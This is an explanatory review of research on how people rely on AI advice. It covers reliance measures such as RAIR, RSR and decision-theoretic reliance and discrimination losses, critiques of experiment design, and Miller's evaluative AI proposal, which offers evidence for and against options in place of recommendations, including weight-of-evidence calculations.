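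| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlights |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy alone | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy with the AI | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Highlights raised RAIR (p = .05) and did not significantly change RSR (p = .54). Schemmer and colleagues concluded that the highlights had reduced underreliance without simply making people more compliant. The evidence for this is thin, because the RAIR result is borderline and they tested the two rates separately, so they did not show that RAIR rose more than RSR fell. An earlier, smaller study by the same team in 2022 had found signs that explanations lowered RSR.

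People who saw only the verdict switched to the AI's answer 30% of the time when it was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong. Their RSR of 72% therefore reflects a tendency to reject most advice, although the paper interprets it as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. With highlights, the figures were 39% and 31%, a larger but still small difference. People who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, as one would expect if trust makes people accept more advice, whether right or wrong.

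*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations that included examples raised RAIR by between 0.3% and 32.9% compared with explanations based only on features (99% confidence interval). They also lowered RSR by between 1.0% and 24.6% compared with no explanation (95% interval). It helps to have both numbers, because a single score could have shown an improvement, a decline or no change, depending on how often the AI was right. Chen and colleagues had earlier found roughly the reverse when they showed people similar cases, perhaps because they also showed the AI's record on those cases.

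The measure requires people to answer before they see the advice, which may itself change how much they rely on it. Buçinca and colleagues used this procedure as a cognitive forcing design, and the radiologists in Fogliato's study hardly ever changed an answer once they had given one. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that it may have caused the low RAIR in their experiment. They suggest that researchers could instead predict each person's first answer from the answers of people who worked without AI. This would leave the task unchanged, but the first answer would be estimated rather than observed.

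### Accepting too much, or accepting the wrong advice

The usual vocabulary can also lead to contradictory conclusions about the same person. Ana's 79 is below the classifier's 80, so she would have done better by accepting every recommendation, which sounds like underreliance. Yet she accepted 6 of the 10 recommendations that would mislead her and rejected only 5 of the 20 that would correct her, which sounds like overreliance. Guo, Wu, Hullman and colleagues (2024) pointed out this kind of contradiction in published studies in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They propose comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information.

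This ideal decision-maker sees the case, the person's answer and the AI's. She knows how often each is right in cases like this one, and always picks the answer with the higher expected payoff. Guo and colleagues call her expected score the rational benchmark. The rational baseline is the higher of the scores that the person and the AI get alone, which is 80 in the loan example. They argue that an explanation can help real people score closer to the benchmark but cannot raise it, because the explanation contains nothing that the ideal decision-maker couldn't already get from the case and the recommendation.

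Suppose that the 30 disagreements about loans fall into two groups that an officer can recognise. In 10 of them the applicant has an irregular income, and the officer is right on 8. In the other 20 the classifier is right on 18. The best policy is to trust the officer about irregular incomes and the classifier about the rest, which gives 60 + 8 + 18 = 86 correct decisions.

Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. The ideal level here is 20 out of 30, and anyone above it overrelies in their sense of the word. They then ask how well somebody could do while accepting advice exactly as often as this person does, but on the best possible cases. Ana accepts 21 times. If she accepted all 20 recommendations on regular incomes and one on an irregular income, she would expect to get

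$$60 + 18 + (1 \times 0.2) + (9 \times 0.8) = 85.4$$

She loses the difference between 86 and 85.4 by accepting recommendations slightly too often, and the difference between 85.4 and her actual 79 by accepting the wrong ones.

| Officer | Disagreements in which the officer accepts | Best score at that level | Actual score | Lost by accepting too much or too little | Lost by poor discrimination |
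|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 21 of 30 | 85.4 | 79 | 0.6 | 6.4 |
| Ben | 27 of 30 | 81.8 | 79 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Cara | 17 of 30 | 83.6 | 83 | 2.4 | 0.6 |

In symbols, let $R$ be the benchmark, $R_0$ the baseline, $R_m$ the best score at the person's own reliance level and $B$ the actual score. The two losses are

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R_m}{R - R_0}, \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R_m - B}{R - R_0}$$

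Dividing by $R - R_0$, which is 6 here, expresses each loss as a share of the most that working together could add.

Ana and Ben have the same score but need different help. Telling Ana how accurate the classifier is overall would do little for her, since she already accepts its recommendations about as often as she should. Ben should accept them less often. Cara chooses well but is a little too sceptical. Ben doesn't discriminate at all, yet he loses less to poor discrimination than Ana does, because someone who accepts 27 recommendations out of 30 has few chances to choose badly. The discrimination loss therefore counts correct decisions lost and shouldn't be read as a measure of skill.

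### Three experiments, analysed again

Guo and colleagues applied this to the LSAT task from Bansal's experiment. People with AI help had outperformed both the AI and unassisted people, but had achieved only a small part of the available gain. They accepted the AI's answers more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, as Bansal and colleagues had suspected, but this caused very little loss in performance. Nearly all of the loss came from misjudging which answers to accept. Explanations did not significantly reduce either loss. If this is right, the remedy is to show people where the AI tends to succeed and fail, because adjusting their general level of trust would achieve little.

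The strength of this evidence depends on the benchmark. Each LSAT question appears only once, so the data can't show how often the AI is right on similar questions. Guo and colleagues' main estimate treats the observed results as the whole truth, so their ideal decision-maker knows whether the person or the AI is right on every question. Anyone will seem bad at telling which of the two is right when compared with that decision-maker. Guo and colleagues also made a more cautious estimate by grouping similar cases, and report that it confirmed their conclusions.

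In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, even the ideal decision-maker did only marginally better than the AI alone, because people's own answers added little. Guo and colleagues considered the experiment badly suited to studying complementary performance, which was impossible in practice from the outset. They could still compare the displays. Telling people how accurate the AI was and showing them a heatmap of important words led to similar reliance losses, but the accuracy figure led to a smaller discrimination loss.

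In the last experiment, by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some answered before they saw the AI's prediction, which made no clear difference to accuracy in the original analysis. In the new analysis, they had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss, which fits the experiments on cognitive forcing rather well.

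The framework covers only a choice between two given answers. Guo and colleagues leave to later work cases such as estimating a house price, where a person usually settles on a figure between her own and the AI's. They also admit that a person can discriminate badly because she misjudges either the AI or herself, and their method does not distinguish between these causes.

### Judging by the outcome or by what the person could know

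Even the ideal loan officer gets some of the disagreements wrong. She follows the classifier on all 20 regular incomes, where it is wrong twice, and overrules it on all 10 irregular ones, where it is right twice. By the usual definition, she overrelies twice and underrelies twice, although she makes the best possible choice every time. Her RAIR is 0.90 and her RSR is 0.80, and no officer with the same information could expect a higher score.

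Fok and Weld, in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which they call outcome-graded, because it depends on whether the AI's advice turned out to be right. Suppose two loan applications are identical and the AI says that both applicants will repay, but one defaults. Under this definition, following the AI was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, though nobody could have told the applicants apart in advance. The definition also counts a person who is right 60% of the time as wrong to follow an AI that is right 99.999% of the time if the AI happens to be wrong, even though following it was sensible.

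They prefer what they call strategy-graded reliance, which means that people follow the AI when they should expect it to do better than they would. What they should expect depends on what they know. Someone who knows only their own track record and the AI's should always follow whichever is better, and can never outperform it. A photographer who knows that automatic exposure goes wrong in snow can override it there and leave it on elsewhere. Someone who knows that an AI rarely raises false alarms can accept its positive results and check its negative ones.

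Outcome grading can also be too generous. In Fok and Weld's earlier example of the AI that is right only 10% of the time, both people get nearly perfect marks for reliance, although one is far more accurate than the other. Fok and Weld would prefer that researchers either use the strategy-graded definition or drop the term "appropriate reliance" and report performance. Guo and colleagues say their framework turns the strategy-graded idea into something researchers can calculate.

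There are still practical reasons to measure outcomes. To calculate RAIR and RSR, a researcher needs only the first answer, the advice, the final answer and the correct answer. Grading strategies requires a model of what each participant could have known, and the trouble with the LSAT benchmark shows how hard that is to build. When two groups see the same cases, bad luck with the AI's errors affects both equally, so outcome rates can still show which display works better, but not how far either group is from the best it could have done. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge this limit when they call a perfect 1 on both rates a theoretical goal, since nobody can detect errors that follow no pattern.

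### Participants who could not have known the best answer

If people should be judged by what they could know, experimenters have to give them enough information. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (which appeared in 2025 as *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*) that many do not. By their test, a perfectly rational participant must be able to work out the best decision from what the experiment provides. If an experiment fails this test, a participant's departure from the best decision is not evidence of bias.

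They illustrate this with an imaginary study in which 500 people decide whether to book flights, with help from an AI that predicts delays. Participants learn that the AI is right 80% of the time and see its "confidence" in each prediction. Those who also see explanations follow wrong predictions more often, and the researchers conclude that explanations promote overreliance. But the researchers never told participants how often flights are delayed or which probability the confidence figure represented, and gave them no feedback, so even a flawless reasoner could not have calculated the chance of a delay. The researchers could have fixed this by stating the probability that each prediction was right, or by first showing participants past flights with their predictions and outcomes.

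Participants also need to know what counts as a good decision. In one version of the example, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Flight on time | Flight delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Book | +$0.50 | −$1.00 |
| Don't book | −$0.50 | +$0.80 |

If the chance of a delay is $q$, booking is better when

$$0.5(1-q) - q > -0.5(1-q) + 0.8q$$

which works out at $q < 0.36$. A participant should therefore turn down a flight with a 40% chance of delay, even though an AI that predicts "on time" is probably right. A researcher who only checked whether people followed right predictions would record most of these refusals as underreliance.

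Hullman and colleagues examined 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions. The researchers in 39 of them concluded that people's decisions were flawed in some way, but only 10 of those 39 studies had given participants a well-defined problem in at least one condition.

The objection applies to the hotel-review experiment too. Participants weren't told how accurate the AI was and got feedback on only two practice reviews. If they had known that it was right 86% of the time in general, they would have had good reason to accept almost all of its verdicts, but they would then have scored only about 50% on the reviews the researchers had selected. The right level of acceptance for these participants is therefore unclear, so their low RAIR can't show that they were irrationally stubborn.

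Outcome feedback, telling people the right answer after each decision, could supply some of the missing knowledge. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) takes up Hullman's objection and examines 74 studies of people working with AI, of which only 10 included a condition with such feedback. The typical study was a single session of about 30 decisions with no practice. Hullman and colleagues warn that people learn little from any one case, so feedback alone would require many more decisions.

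A defender of these experiments might reply that participants don't need all that information, since doctors and loan officers seldom have it at work either. The reply has some force where researchers only compare displays. If they assign participants to displays at random, and those who see explanations follow more wrong advice, the explanations caused this, whatever the participants knew. Hullman and colleagues would answer that people who have to guess the rules all guess differently, which makes such comparisons noisier and harder to interpret. Their objection is strongest against claims about why people went wrong, such as that they were lazy or biased.

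### The measures researchers use

These arguments have only partly changed practice. In their April 2026 review, Raees and Papangelis found 22 experiments published since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance by what people did. Ten used the traditional definition, which counts any agreement with wrong advice as overreliance, and ten used Schemmer's two rates, a quick uptake for a measure introduced in 2023.

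The other two followed Cabitza and colleagues (2023), who ask how much the technology dominates the person and whether that does good or harm. When a person drops a wrong answer for the AI's right one, they call it "beneficial over-reliance", while the traditional definition counts it as appropriate reliance. When the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer are all wrong, the traditional label is overreliance and Cabitza's is "detrimental reliance". Schemmer's rates exclude this case.

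| Measure | Studies using it, out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Overreliance | 13 |
| RAIR | 10 |
| RSR | 9 |
| Underreliance | 8 |
| How often people agree with the AI | 8 |
| How often people switch to the AI's answer | 8 |
| Accuracy where person and AI first disagreed | 5 |

The last of these has the same weakness as team accuracy, although it looks like a compromise between accuracy and the two rates. Ana and Ben both get 19 of their 30 disagreements right, so they score the same.

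More studies reported overreliance than underreliance. A study that reports only overreliance will make a design look good if it discourages people from following advice in general. The review lists cognitive forcing among the methods that improve appropriate reliance, based on the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. Schemmer and colleagues note that this experiment measured overreliance but not underreliance.

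In 20 of the 22 studies, people gave their own answer before seeing the advice in at least part of the study. Most of what researchers know about appropriate reliance therefore comes from people who had already committed to an answer, whereas most software shows its advice without asking for one first. Twenty studies used lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI.

Raees and Papangelis found hardly any work on measuring reliance on generative AI. The two rates and Guo's framework apply only when advice is either right or wrong and the person has their own answer to compare with it. When someone asks a chatbot to draft a report, the draft may not be simply right or wrong, and the person may have no answer of their own. They may keep half of the draft, rewrite a quarter and miss a mistake in the rest.

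## The 2023 proposal to give evidence instead of recommendations

The usual measures of reliance start from a recommendation that a person accepts or rejects. In 2023, Miller, then a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, argued that for many important decisions an AI tool shouldn't give a recommendation. In his alternative, which he called evaluative AI, the person says which options they are considering, and the tool gives evidence for and against each.

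Miller introduces the idea with two imaginary friends, both with a record of excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you which decision they think is right, even when they aren't confident, and then explains why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, tells you what speaks for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise. Suppose a loan officer leans towards approving an applicant. Bluster would say to refuse because the applicant's income is low. Prudence would mention the low income and the steady job, and leave the decision to the officer. Miller argues that most decision support works like Bluster, but when he asked the audience at a talk which friend they would prefer, three people out of more than 100 chose Bluster.

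### What Miller thinks is wrong with recommendations

Miller wants people to control which options they explore and when, which interface designers call an internal locus of control. A doctor who gets a recommendation still makes the final diagnosis, but the tool mainly provides information supporting the diagnosis it recommends, so it gives her little help if she suspects something else. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) provides some evidence that people using hypothesis-driven tools, which follow Miller's approach, set about the same threshold for accepting evidence as people without AI.

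He also objects that explanations mostly justify the recommendation by giving reasons for the tool's answer and against the others, which he considers persuasion. This is true of many tools but not all. In the flu example from the LIME paper, the explanation listed the absence of fatigue as evidence against the predicted diagnosis, and some of the displays that Bansal and colleagues tested highlighted words that favoured the runner-up. However, those tools showed contrary evidence only for options that the classifier had picked.

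A third complaint is that recommendations encourage fixation, which means looking for evidence to support one hypothesis without considering others. Miller thinks fixation often causes both overreliance and underreliance. Someone fixated on the tool's answer accepts it even when it is wrong, and someone fixated on their own answer dismisses good advice.

Finally, he argues that recommendations don't fit the way people decide. This is the most theoretical of his premises, and much of the framework's design depends on it.

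### From a surprising observation to a diagnosis

Abductive reasoning runs from a surprising observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce developed the idea in writings from 1867 to 1902. Many later philosophers have treated it as a single inference: if a hypothesis explains the facts better than any other, it is probably true. Hoffman, Clancey and Mueller (2020), in *Explaining AI as an Exploratory Process*, argue that Peirce meant an activity that takes time, and they divide it into five steps. Miller uses the same five:

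1. Someone observes something they can't explain, such as an unusual mark on a patient's skin.
2. They think of possible explanations.
3. They look for evidence for and against these, which may rule some out or suggest new ones.
4. They settle on one, perhaps provisionally.
5. They reopen the question when new evidence turns up.

In Miller's view, a doctor using a diagnostic tool goes through this process twice, once to explain the patient's symptoms and once to work out why the tool gave its answer. Ordinary explanations help her understand the tool's answer, whereas evaluative AI is meant to help her explain the symptoms.

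| | Explaining a recommendation | Evaluative AI |
|---|---|---|
| What needs explaining | the AI's diagnosis | the patient's symptoms |
| Hypotheses | ways the AI could have reached it | medical conditions |
| Evidence | information about the model | findings for and against each condition |
| Judgement | what caused the AI's diagnosis | how likely each condition is |

Miller bases the framework on a psychological theory of the same process, Data/Frame theory, which Gary Klein and colleagues developed from studies of experts at work. A frame is a provisional account of a situation, such as a diagnosis. Klein's *Data-Frame Theory* describes making sense of a situation as "fitting data into a frame and fitting a frame around the data". In Miller's summary, experts intuitively arrive at a few likely frames, then examine them one by one. They use each frame to decide what to look for next, and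 adjust or drop it based on what they find.

Hoffman and colleagues consider the two accounts compatible, with one important difference. Peirce's steps read like a sequence, while in Klein's theory the frame also determines what counts as data, so the process loops. A tool therefore needs more than a fixed list of evidence. A doctor who starts to suspect melanoma may notice something about the lesion that she had ignored, and the tool should let her add it. Miller does suggest letting people change the evidence and ask the tool to reassess.

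Hoffman and colleagues conclude that abduction must usually be closer to the slower process in the Data/Frame theory than to the quick recognition Klein found in fire commanders. A dermatologist who correctly recognises a lesion at a glance has little use for a list of hypotheses, so evaluative AI should help most with the cases she doesn't recognise.

Laying out evidence on both sides was not a new idea. Hoffman and colleagues describe a 2003 tutoring system by Kees van Dongen and others that encouraged trainees to list several hypotheses, then the evidence for and against each. It was meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. But the trainees had to supply the evidence themselves, whereas Miller wants the tool to find it.

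### Thirty-nine anaesthetists and a blocked tube

Miller relies on a doctoral thesis for the claim that good decision-makers look for evidence against their own ideas. The thesis, Rudolph's *Into the big muddy and out again* (2003), studied how trainee anaesthetists handled a simulated emergency. *The Dynamics of Diagnosing* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2008) describes the simulation in detail. Each of 39 advanced residents took over the care of a mannequin representing a 29-year-old woman who urgently needed her appendix out. Her blood oxygen then began to fall. Asthma, a collapsed lung or too little of the paralysing drug could each have explained the fall, but there was evidence against all of them. The actual cause was mucus partly blocking her breathing tube.

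Rudolph sorted the residents into four groups. Stalled residents barely came up with a diagnosis. Fixated residents quickly chose a plausible wrong diagnosis and stuck to it. Vagabond residents jumped from one diagnosis to another without testing any thoroughly. Adaptive residents worked through several steps of the standard treatments, which let them rule diagnoses out.

| | Stalled | Fixated | Vagabonds | Adaptive |
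|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 2 | 11 | 17 | 9 |
| Solved the breathing problem | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Diagnoses considered, on average | 1.5 | 3.8 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| Times they considered their favourite | 3.0 | 10.0 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Different treatment steps for a diagnosis | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.6 |

Miller concludes that keeping an open mind about every option works little better than fixation, and that the best decisions come from people who jump to an initial conclusion and then look for evidence against it. The figures support testing a conclusion more than they support jumping to one. Adaptive residents considered five diagnoses on average, more than the fixated ones and only about one fewer than the vagabonds. They differed most clearly in how many treatment steps they tried. Rudolph drew up the four groups from the same sessions, so the study also can't show how well this pattern would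 predict success among other doctors.

A bigger problem for Miller is that 11 of the 39 residents fixated even though nobody had given them a recommendation, so removing recommendations can't be enough to prevent fixation. A tool that commented only on the diagnoses a resident raised might have been given the same wrong one ten times. It could still have helped by showing the evidence against that diagnosis each time, whether or not the resident asked for it.

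The timing of that evidence probably matters too. In Morrison and colleagues' mathematical model of the residents' behaviour, the more plausible a doctor finds a diagnosis, the less weight they give to new signs, which makes the diagnosis seem more plausible still. If they are right, contrary evidence has to arrive early. In the operating room, new evidence often came from taking the next treatment step. A tool that only sorts recorded findings would not have supplied it, so in emergencies like this one, a suggestion about what to test next might be more useful than a list.

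### Seven possible diagnoses for a skin lesion

Miller sketches an interface for a task from a 2018 competition, in which a program sorts magnified images of skin lesions into seven categories: melanoma, melanocytic naevus (a mole), basal cell carcinoma, actinic keratosis, benign keratosis, dermatofibroma and vascular lesion.

The doctor sees the image, the lesion's location on the body, and a note that it itches, bleeds and has changed colour. The tool shows three likely diagnoses in bold: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis. It does not indicate which is most likely. Miller chose these three for illustration and admits that they would rarely make a shortlist together.

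Suppose the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma. The tool lists the lesion's location on the back, its colour, the scarring and the bleeding as evidence for that diagnosis, and the asymmetric shape, the itchiness and the recent change of colour as evidence against it. Asymmetry and change are well-known warning signs of melanoma, so she might next ask for the evidence for and against melanoma, or compare the two diagnoses directly. The tool could also show her similar lesions from past patients. She then makes the diagnosis, using any information she has that the tool lacks.

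Miller wants the tool to record a doctor's decision, the evidence for and against it, and her reasons for rejecting the alternatives. The record should include evidence that only she had. Another doctor could then reopen the case without starting again.

With contrastive explanation, the tool would begin the same consultation with a diagnosis, such as basal cell carcinoma. If the doctor asked why it wasn't melanoma, the tool would show her the evidence favouring its diagnosis over melanoma. It would not show her why melanoma might still be right, or help her compare melanoma with actinic keratosis. Under cognitive forcing, she would get the same one-sided explanation later, or only on request. Miller likens this to Bluster pausing before stating an opinion. In evaluative AI, the doctor chooses which options to examine and sees the evidence against the one she favours.

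To compare the designs more systematically, Miller adapts a 2012 list by Yates and Potworowski of ten issues that come up in any decision, from whether it is needed to how to carry it out. He keeps the five he considers most relevant to explainable decision support and adds a sixth criterion, that people should be able to understand the tool.

| Good support helps people to | Recommendation with explanation | Cognitive forcing | Evaluative AI |
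|---|---|---|---|
| find options and narrow them down | no | partly | yes |
| see what each option could lead to | partly | partly | yes |
| judge which outcomes are likely | partly | partly | yes |
| see how good or bad the outcomes are for those affected | no | no | no |
| weigh options against each other | partly | partly | yes |
| understand how the tool works and when it fails | yes | yes | yes |

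"Partly" means the tool gives the information only for the option it recommends. These are Miller's assessments of how the designs should work, and he did not measure any of them. The skin-lesion sketch doesn't justify all of its marks, because it doesn't show the doctor how the tool works or when it fails.

No design in the table helps people weigh how much the outcomes matter. This is a large gap for skin lesions, because missing a melanoma is far worse than removing a harmless mole. A doctor may be right to biopsy a lesion even if the evidence mostly favours a benign diagnosis, but she can't work out from a balanced list of evidence how strong the case for melanoma has to be before she acts.

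### Which decisions Miller had in mind

Miller thinks evaluative AI suits medium- or high-stakes decisions that are made infrequently, by someone who is accountable for the result and has time to explore the options. Recommendations can be useful when little is at stake or time is short, and may be the best way to improve decisions made in large numbers. By this standard, evaluative AI suits a dermatologist with a difficult lesion, but not an online worker judging beer reviews for a few cents each, like many participants in the earlier experiments.

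He also keeps most of explainable AI, which is why his paper's title declares it dead and then wishes it long life. Evidence can come from feature attribution, similar cases, contrastive explanations or weight of evidence, which measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another. He still wants explanations to be contrastive, selective, interactive and causal, as he argued in earlier work on how people explain things to each other. Explainable AI also has uses outside decision support, such as checking that a model complies with regulations or learning something new from its data.

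The framework does not specify how a tool should calculate or combine the evidence. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool for skin images, but researchers are still looking for a general method. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda for using computational argumentation, a branch of AI in which programs represent claims as arguments that support or attack one another. Yin, Miller and colleagues hope that several models, with different sources and styles of reasoning, could debate the hypotheses this way.

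### Would people who skip explanations read evidence?

Miller raises this objection himself and calls it "a very real risk". He answers that people will find it easier to engage with a tool that gives them control and follows a process they would use anyway, whereas a recommendation interrupts that process. In a later talk, he said that one false assumption of earlier work was that people look to machines for recommendations and explanations.

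Miller's own experience gives some reason for doubt. In a study he describes, expert board-game players had an AI assistant, but many of them paid little attention to its recommendations. Adding explanations didn't help because they mostly ignored those too. Miller could reply that the players ignored the assistant because it interrupted them. But if they ignored it because they didn't care about a machine's input, they would ignore its evidence as well.

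Easy access to the evidence may matter more than whether it comes with a recommendation. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, most people never opened a link to a source. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants could open the evidence next to the AI's prediction and explanation, and the explanations referred to that evidence. When participants used the evidence, they relied less on the AI's advice and were more confident in their decisions. This is encouraging, but they may have opened the evidence on claims where they already doubted the AI.

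The first direct tests of Miller's idea had conflicting results. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) found that evidence led to better decisions than recommendations did, but *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no improvement.

The show of hands for Prudence is poor evidence that people would use such a tool. Miller describes Bluster as someone who gives opinions even without confidence in them, which makes Prudence sound better before anyone has used either. The audience also didn't have to do the extra work of using Prudence. In the meal experiments, people preferred the explanations that left them worse at catching errors. Miller doesn't seem to treat the vote as a forecast, because he expects people in experiments to choose less work and get worse results. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study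 that adopts his framework, also warns that decision-makers may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation. Miller replies that a tool can still take less work than deciding without support, by showing only the likely hypotheses or putting the most important evidence first.

### Shortlists that work like recommendations

Singling out the likely hypotheses brings back some of the problem Miller wanted to solve. For example, a tool that lists seven diagnoses and puts three in bold is effectively recommending that people ignore the other four. He suggests that a tool could highlight every option whose probability is close enough to that of the most likely one, perhaps without showing the probabilities, since people might fixate on the highest.

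Suppose that "close enough" means within 0.30 of the highest probability. If the classifier gives melanoma a probability of 0.45, basal cell carcinoma 0.30 and actinic keratosis 0.20, all three go on the shortlist. If it gives melanoma 0.85, no other diagnosis can be close enough, so the doctor sees only melanoma. The tool has then made a recommendation, and it does this when the classifier is most confident, even though confident errors are the ones a doctor most needs help to catch. Requiring the tool to show at least two options would prevent this, but the second option might be too implausible for anyone to take seriously.

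Even a longer shortlist may not hide the tool's prediction. A doctor can click through the three diagnoses and choose the one with the most evidence in its favour. If that evidence comes from the classifier's own weights, she has reconstructed the classifier's answer, including any mistakes. She can check whether the lesion is asymmetric, but she can't check whether the classifier gave asymmetry the right weight unless she already knows how much it should count. Evaluative AI therefore needs expert users for the same reason that ordinary explanations do.

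A shortlist can also leave out the right diagnosis. Miller's sketch reduces this danger by keeping all seven names on the screen, so that the doctor can still select an unlikely one. How often a busy doctor would do so is another matter. If she never looks beyond the shortlist, her accuracy is

$$s \times c$$

where $s$ is how often the shortlist contains the right diagnosis and $c$ is how often she picks it when it is there. With a shortlist that is right 95% of the time, she can't do better than 95%, however good she is.

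### When the AI is much more accurate than the person

The same formula shows what withholding an answer can cost. Let $a$ be the accuracy of the tool's top choice. A doctor who works from the shortlist beats one who always accepts the top choice only if

$$c > \frac{a}{s}$$

If the AI's top choice is right 80% of the time and its shortlist contains the right answer 95% of the time, she has to pick correctly from about 84% of the shortlists that contain the right answer to match the top choice's accuracy. If those figures improve to 93% and 99%, she has to pick correctly from about 94%. The more accurate the AI is, the less room she has to improve on it, and the more accuracy is lost when it withholds its recommendation. In practice, people don't accept every recommendation, so evaluative AI only has to beat the accuracy people reach when they are given recommendations, which the earlier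 experiments showed is often lower than that of the AI alone.

Miller's conditions cover stakes, frequency, time and accountability, but not how accurate the AI is compared with the person. This seems to be the proposal's most important omission. A rare, serious decision by an accountable doctor would meet all his conditions even if the AI were right far more often than she was. Patients might then reasonably object to a tool that didn't show her the AI's answer.

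Recommendations can also lead people to question their own views, as Miller intends contrary evidence to do. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an experiment on time-critical medical decisions. Clinicians made better decisions with a synthesis of the patient's information plus recommendations than with no AI support, while the synthesis alone had no significant effect on the accuracy of their diagnoses. Recommendations that conflicted with a clinician's early view often prompted them to question it. Miller's proposal does not cover emergencies, and a synthesis of information is not the same as evidence for and against each hypothesis. Still, the conflicting recommendations seem to have challenged some clinicians in a way that information alone may not have.

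Miller's research agenda contains a possible compromise. The tool would at first leave the doctor to explore the options and choose one. If her choice differed strongly enough from the tool's assessment, the tool would prompt her to consider the diagnoses it rated most likely. This would leave her in control in most cases. The tool would sometimes offer an answer, which is consistent with Miller's statement that evaluative AI does "not (necessarily)" provide recommendations. The compromise would work only as well as the tool's confidence score, because a tool that assigned high confidence to a wrong diagnosis would interrupt doctors who had the right one.

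## Tools and experiments that test evaluative AI, 2024 to 2026

Miller's proposal did not specify how a tool should produce the evidence for and against each option. The researchers who first built such tools mostly chose weight of evidence, an idea that goes back to Peirce in 1878 and that the statistician I. J. Good popularised from 1950. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, adapted it to explain the outputs of classifiers.

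### Weight of evidence

Suppose a buyer wonders whether a house belongs to the most expensive third of the market. Call that hypothesis $h$ and its opposite $\bar h$. If the buyer observes something about the house, $x$, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each:

$$P(h\mid x)=\frac{P(x\mid h)\,P(h)}{P(x)},\qquad P(\bar h\mid x)=\frac{P(x\mid \bar h)\,P(\bar h)}{P(x)}$$

Dividing one by the other gets rid of $P(x)$, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

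$$\log\frac{P(h\mid x)}{P(\bar h\mid x)}=\log\frac{P(h)}{P(\bar h)}+\log\frac{P(x\mid h)}{P(x\mid \bar h)}$$

The left side is the log odds of $h$ after the observation, and the right side is the log odds before it plus the weight of evidence. The weight is positive if the observation is more probable when $h$ is true than when it is false, negative if it is less probable, and zero if the two probabilities are equal. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) reports a proof by Good that this is the only measure, apart from the choice of scale, that depends on just those two probabilities, combines with the prior to give the new probability, and adds up over several observations.

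The numbers in this example are invented. Before looking, the buyer gives the house a 1/3 probability of being expensive, or odds of 1 to 2. The construction is solid, which is true of 60% of expensive houses and 20% of the others. The house is also old, which is true of 10% of expensive houses and 40% of the others.

| | If expensive | If not | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid construction | 0.6 | 0.2 | log 3 = +1.10 |
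| Old house | 0.1 | 0.4 | log 0.25 = −1.39 |
| Total | | | −0.29 |

The odds become 0.5 × 3 × 0.25 = 0.375, a probability of about 27%, which is only slightly below the initial 33%. The total of −0.29 is small, as it would be for an unremarkable house, because strong evidence on each side nearly cancels out. If the buyer knows that the owner has just rebuilt the house, and therefore ignores its age, the probability rises to 60%. Two bars pointing in opposite directions would show the buyer that there is strong evidence on both sides, which a recommendation of "not expensive" or a probability of 27% would not.

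### When the weights don't add up

Adding the weights is exact only if the features are independent of each other both among expensive houses and among the rest. Suppose that every house with solid construction also has a good kitchen, and that no other house does. The kitchen then tells the buyer nothing new, but a tool that treats it as independent adds another 1.10. On construction and kitchen alone, it would put the probability at 82% when the correct figure is 60%. The general rule is

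$$\text{woe}(h:x_1,x_2)=\text{woe}(h:x_1)+\text{woe}(h:x_2\mid x_1)$$

where the last term is the weight of the second feature once the first is known. Working that out requires knowing how all the features go together, so tools often fall back on naive Bayes, a simple classifier that assumes independence within each category. With more than two categories even this assumption isn't enough. "Not expensive" covers both cheap and mid-priced houses, and within that mixture a bad kitchen makes a house more likely to be cheap and so more likely to be old.

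Yin and colleagues want to replace weight of evidence with computational argumentation, partly because it can represent such connections. In their invented medical example, symptoms support or attack diagnoses, which in turn support or attack treatments. Each claim starts with a weight, and an algorithm calculates its final strength from the claims connected to it. Antivirals and antibiotics tie at 0.40, ahead of a bronchodilator at 0.31. A doctor who disagrees can change a weight or add a claim and see how the ranking changes. Yin and colleagues describe the ranking as the system's preferences, not a decision, but a busy doctor may look only at the top of the list.

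Weight of evidence also leaves out how common a condition is to begin with. If 2% of the lesions a doctor sees are melanomas, a finding ten times as probable with melanoma as without it raises the probability of melanoma to only about 17%. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues regard separating the prior from the evidence as an advantage, since people tend to neglect base rates, and their display shows both. In their study of ten machine learning practitioners, however, seven had trouble understanding and using the priors, and two gave wrong answers because they confused a negative weight with a negative value of the feature. Doctors would presumably need some training too.

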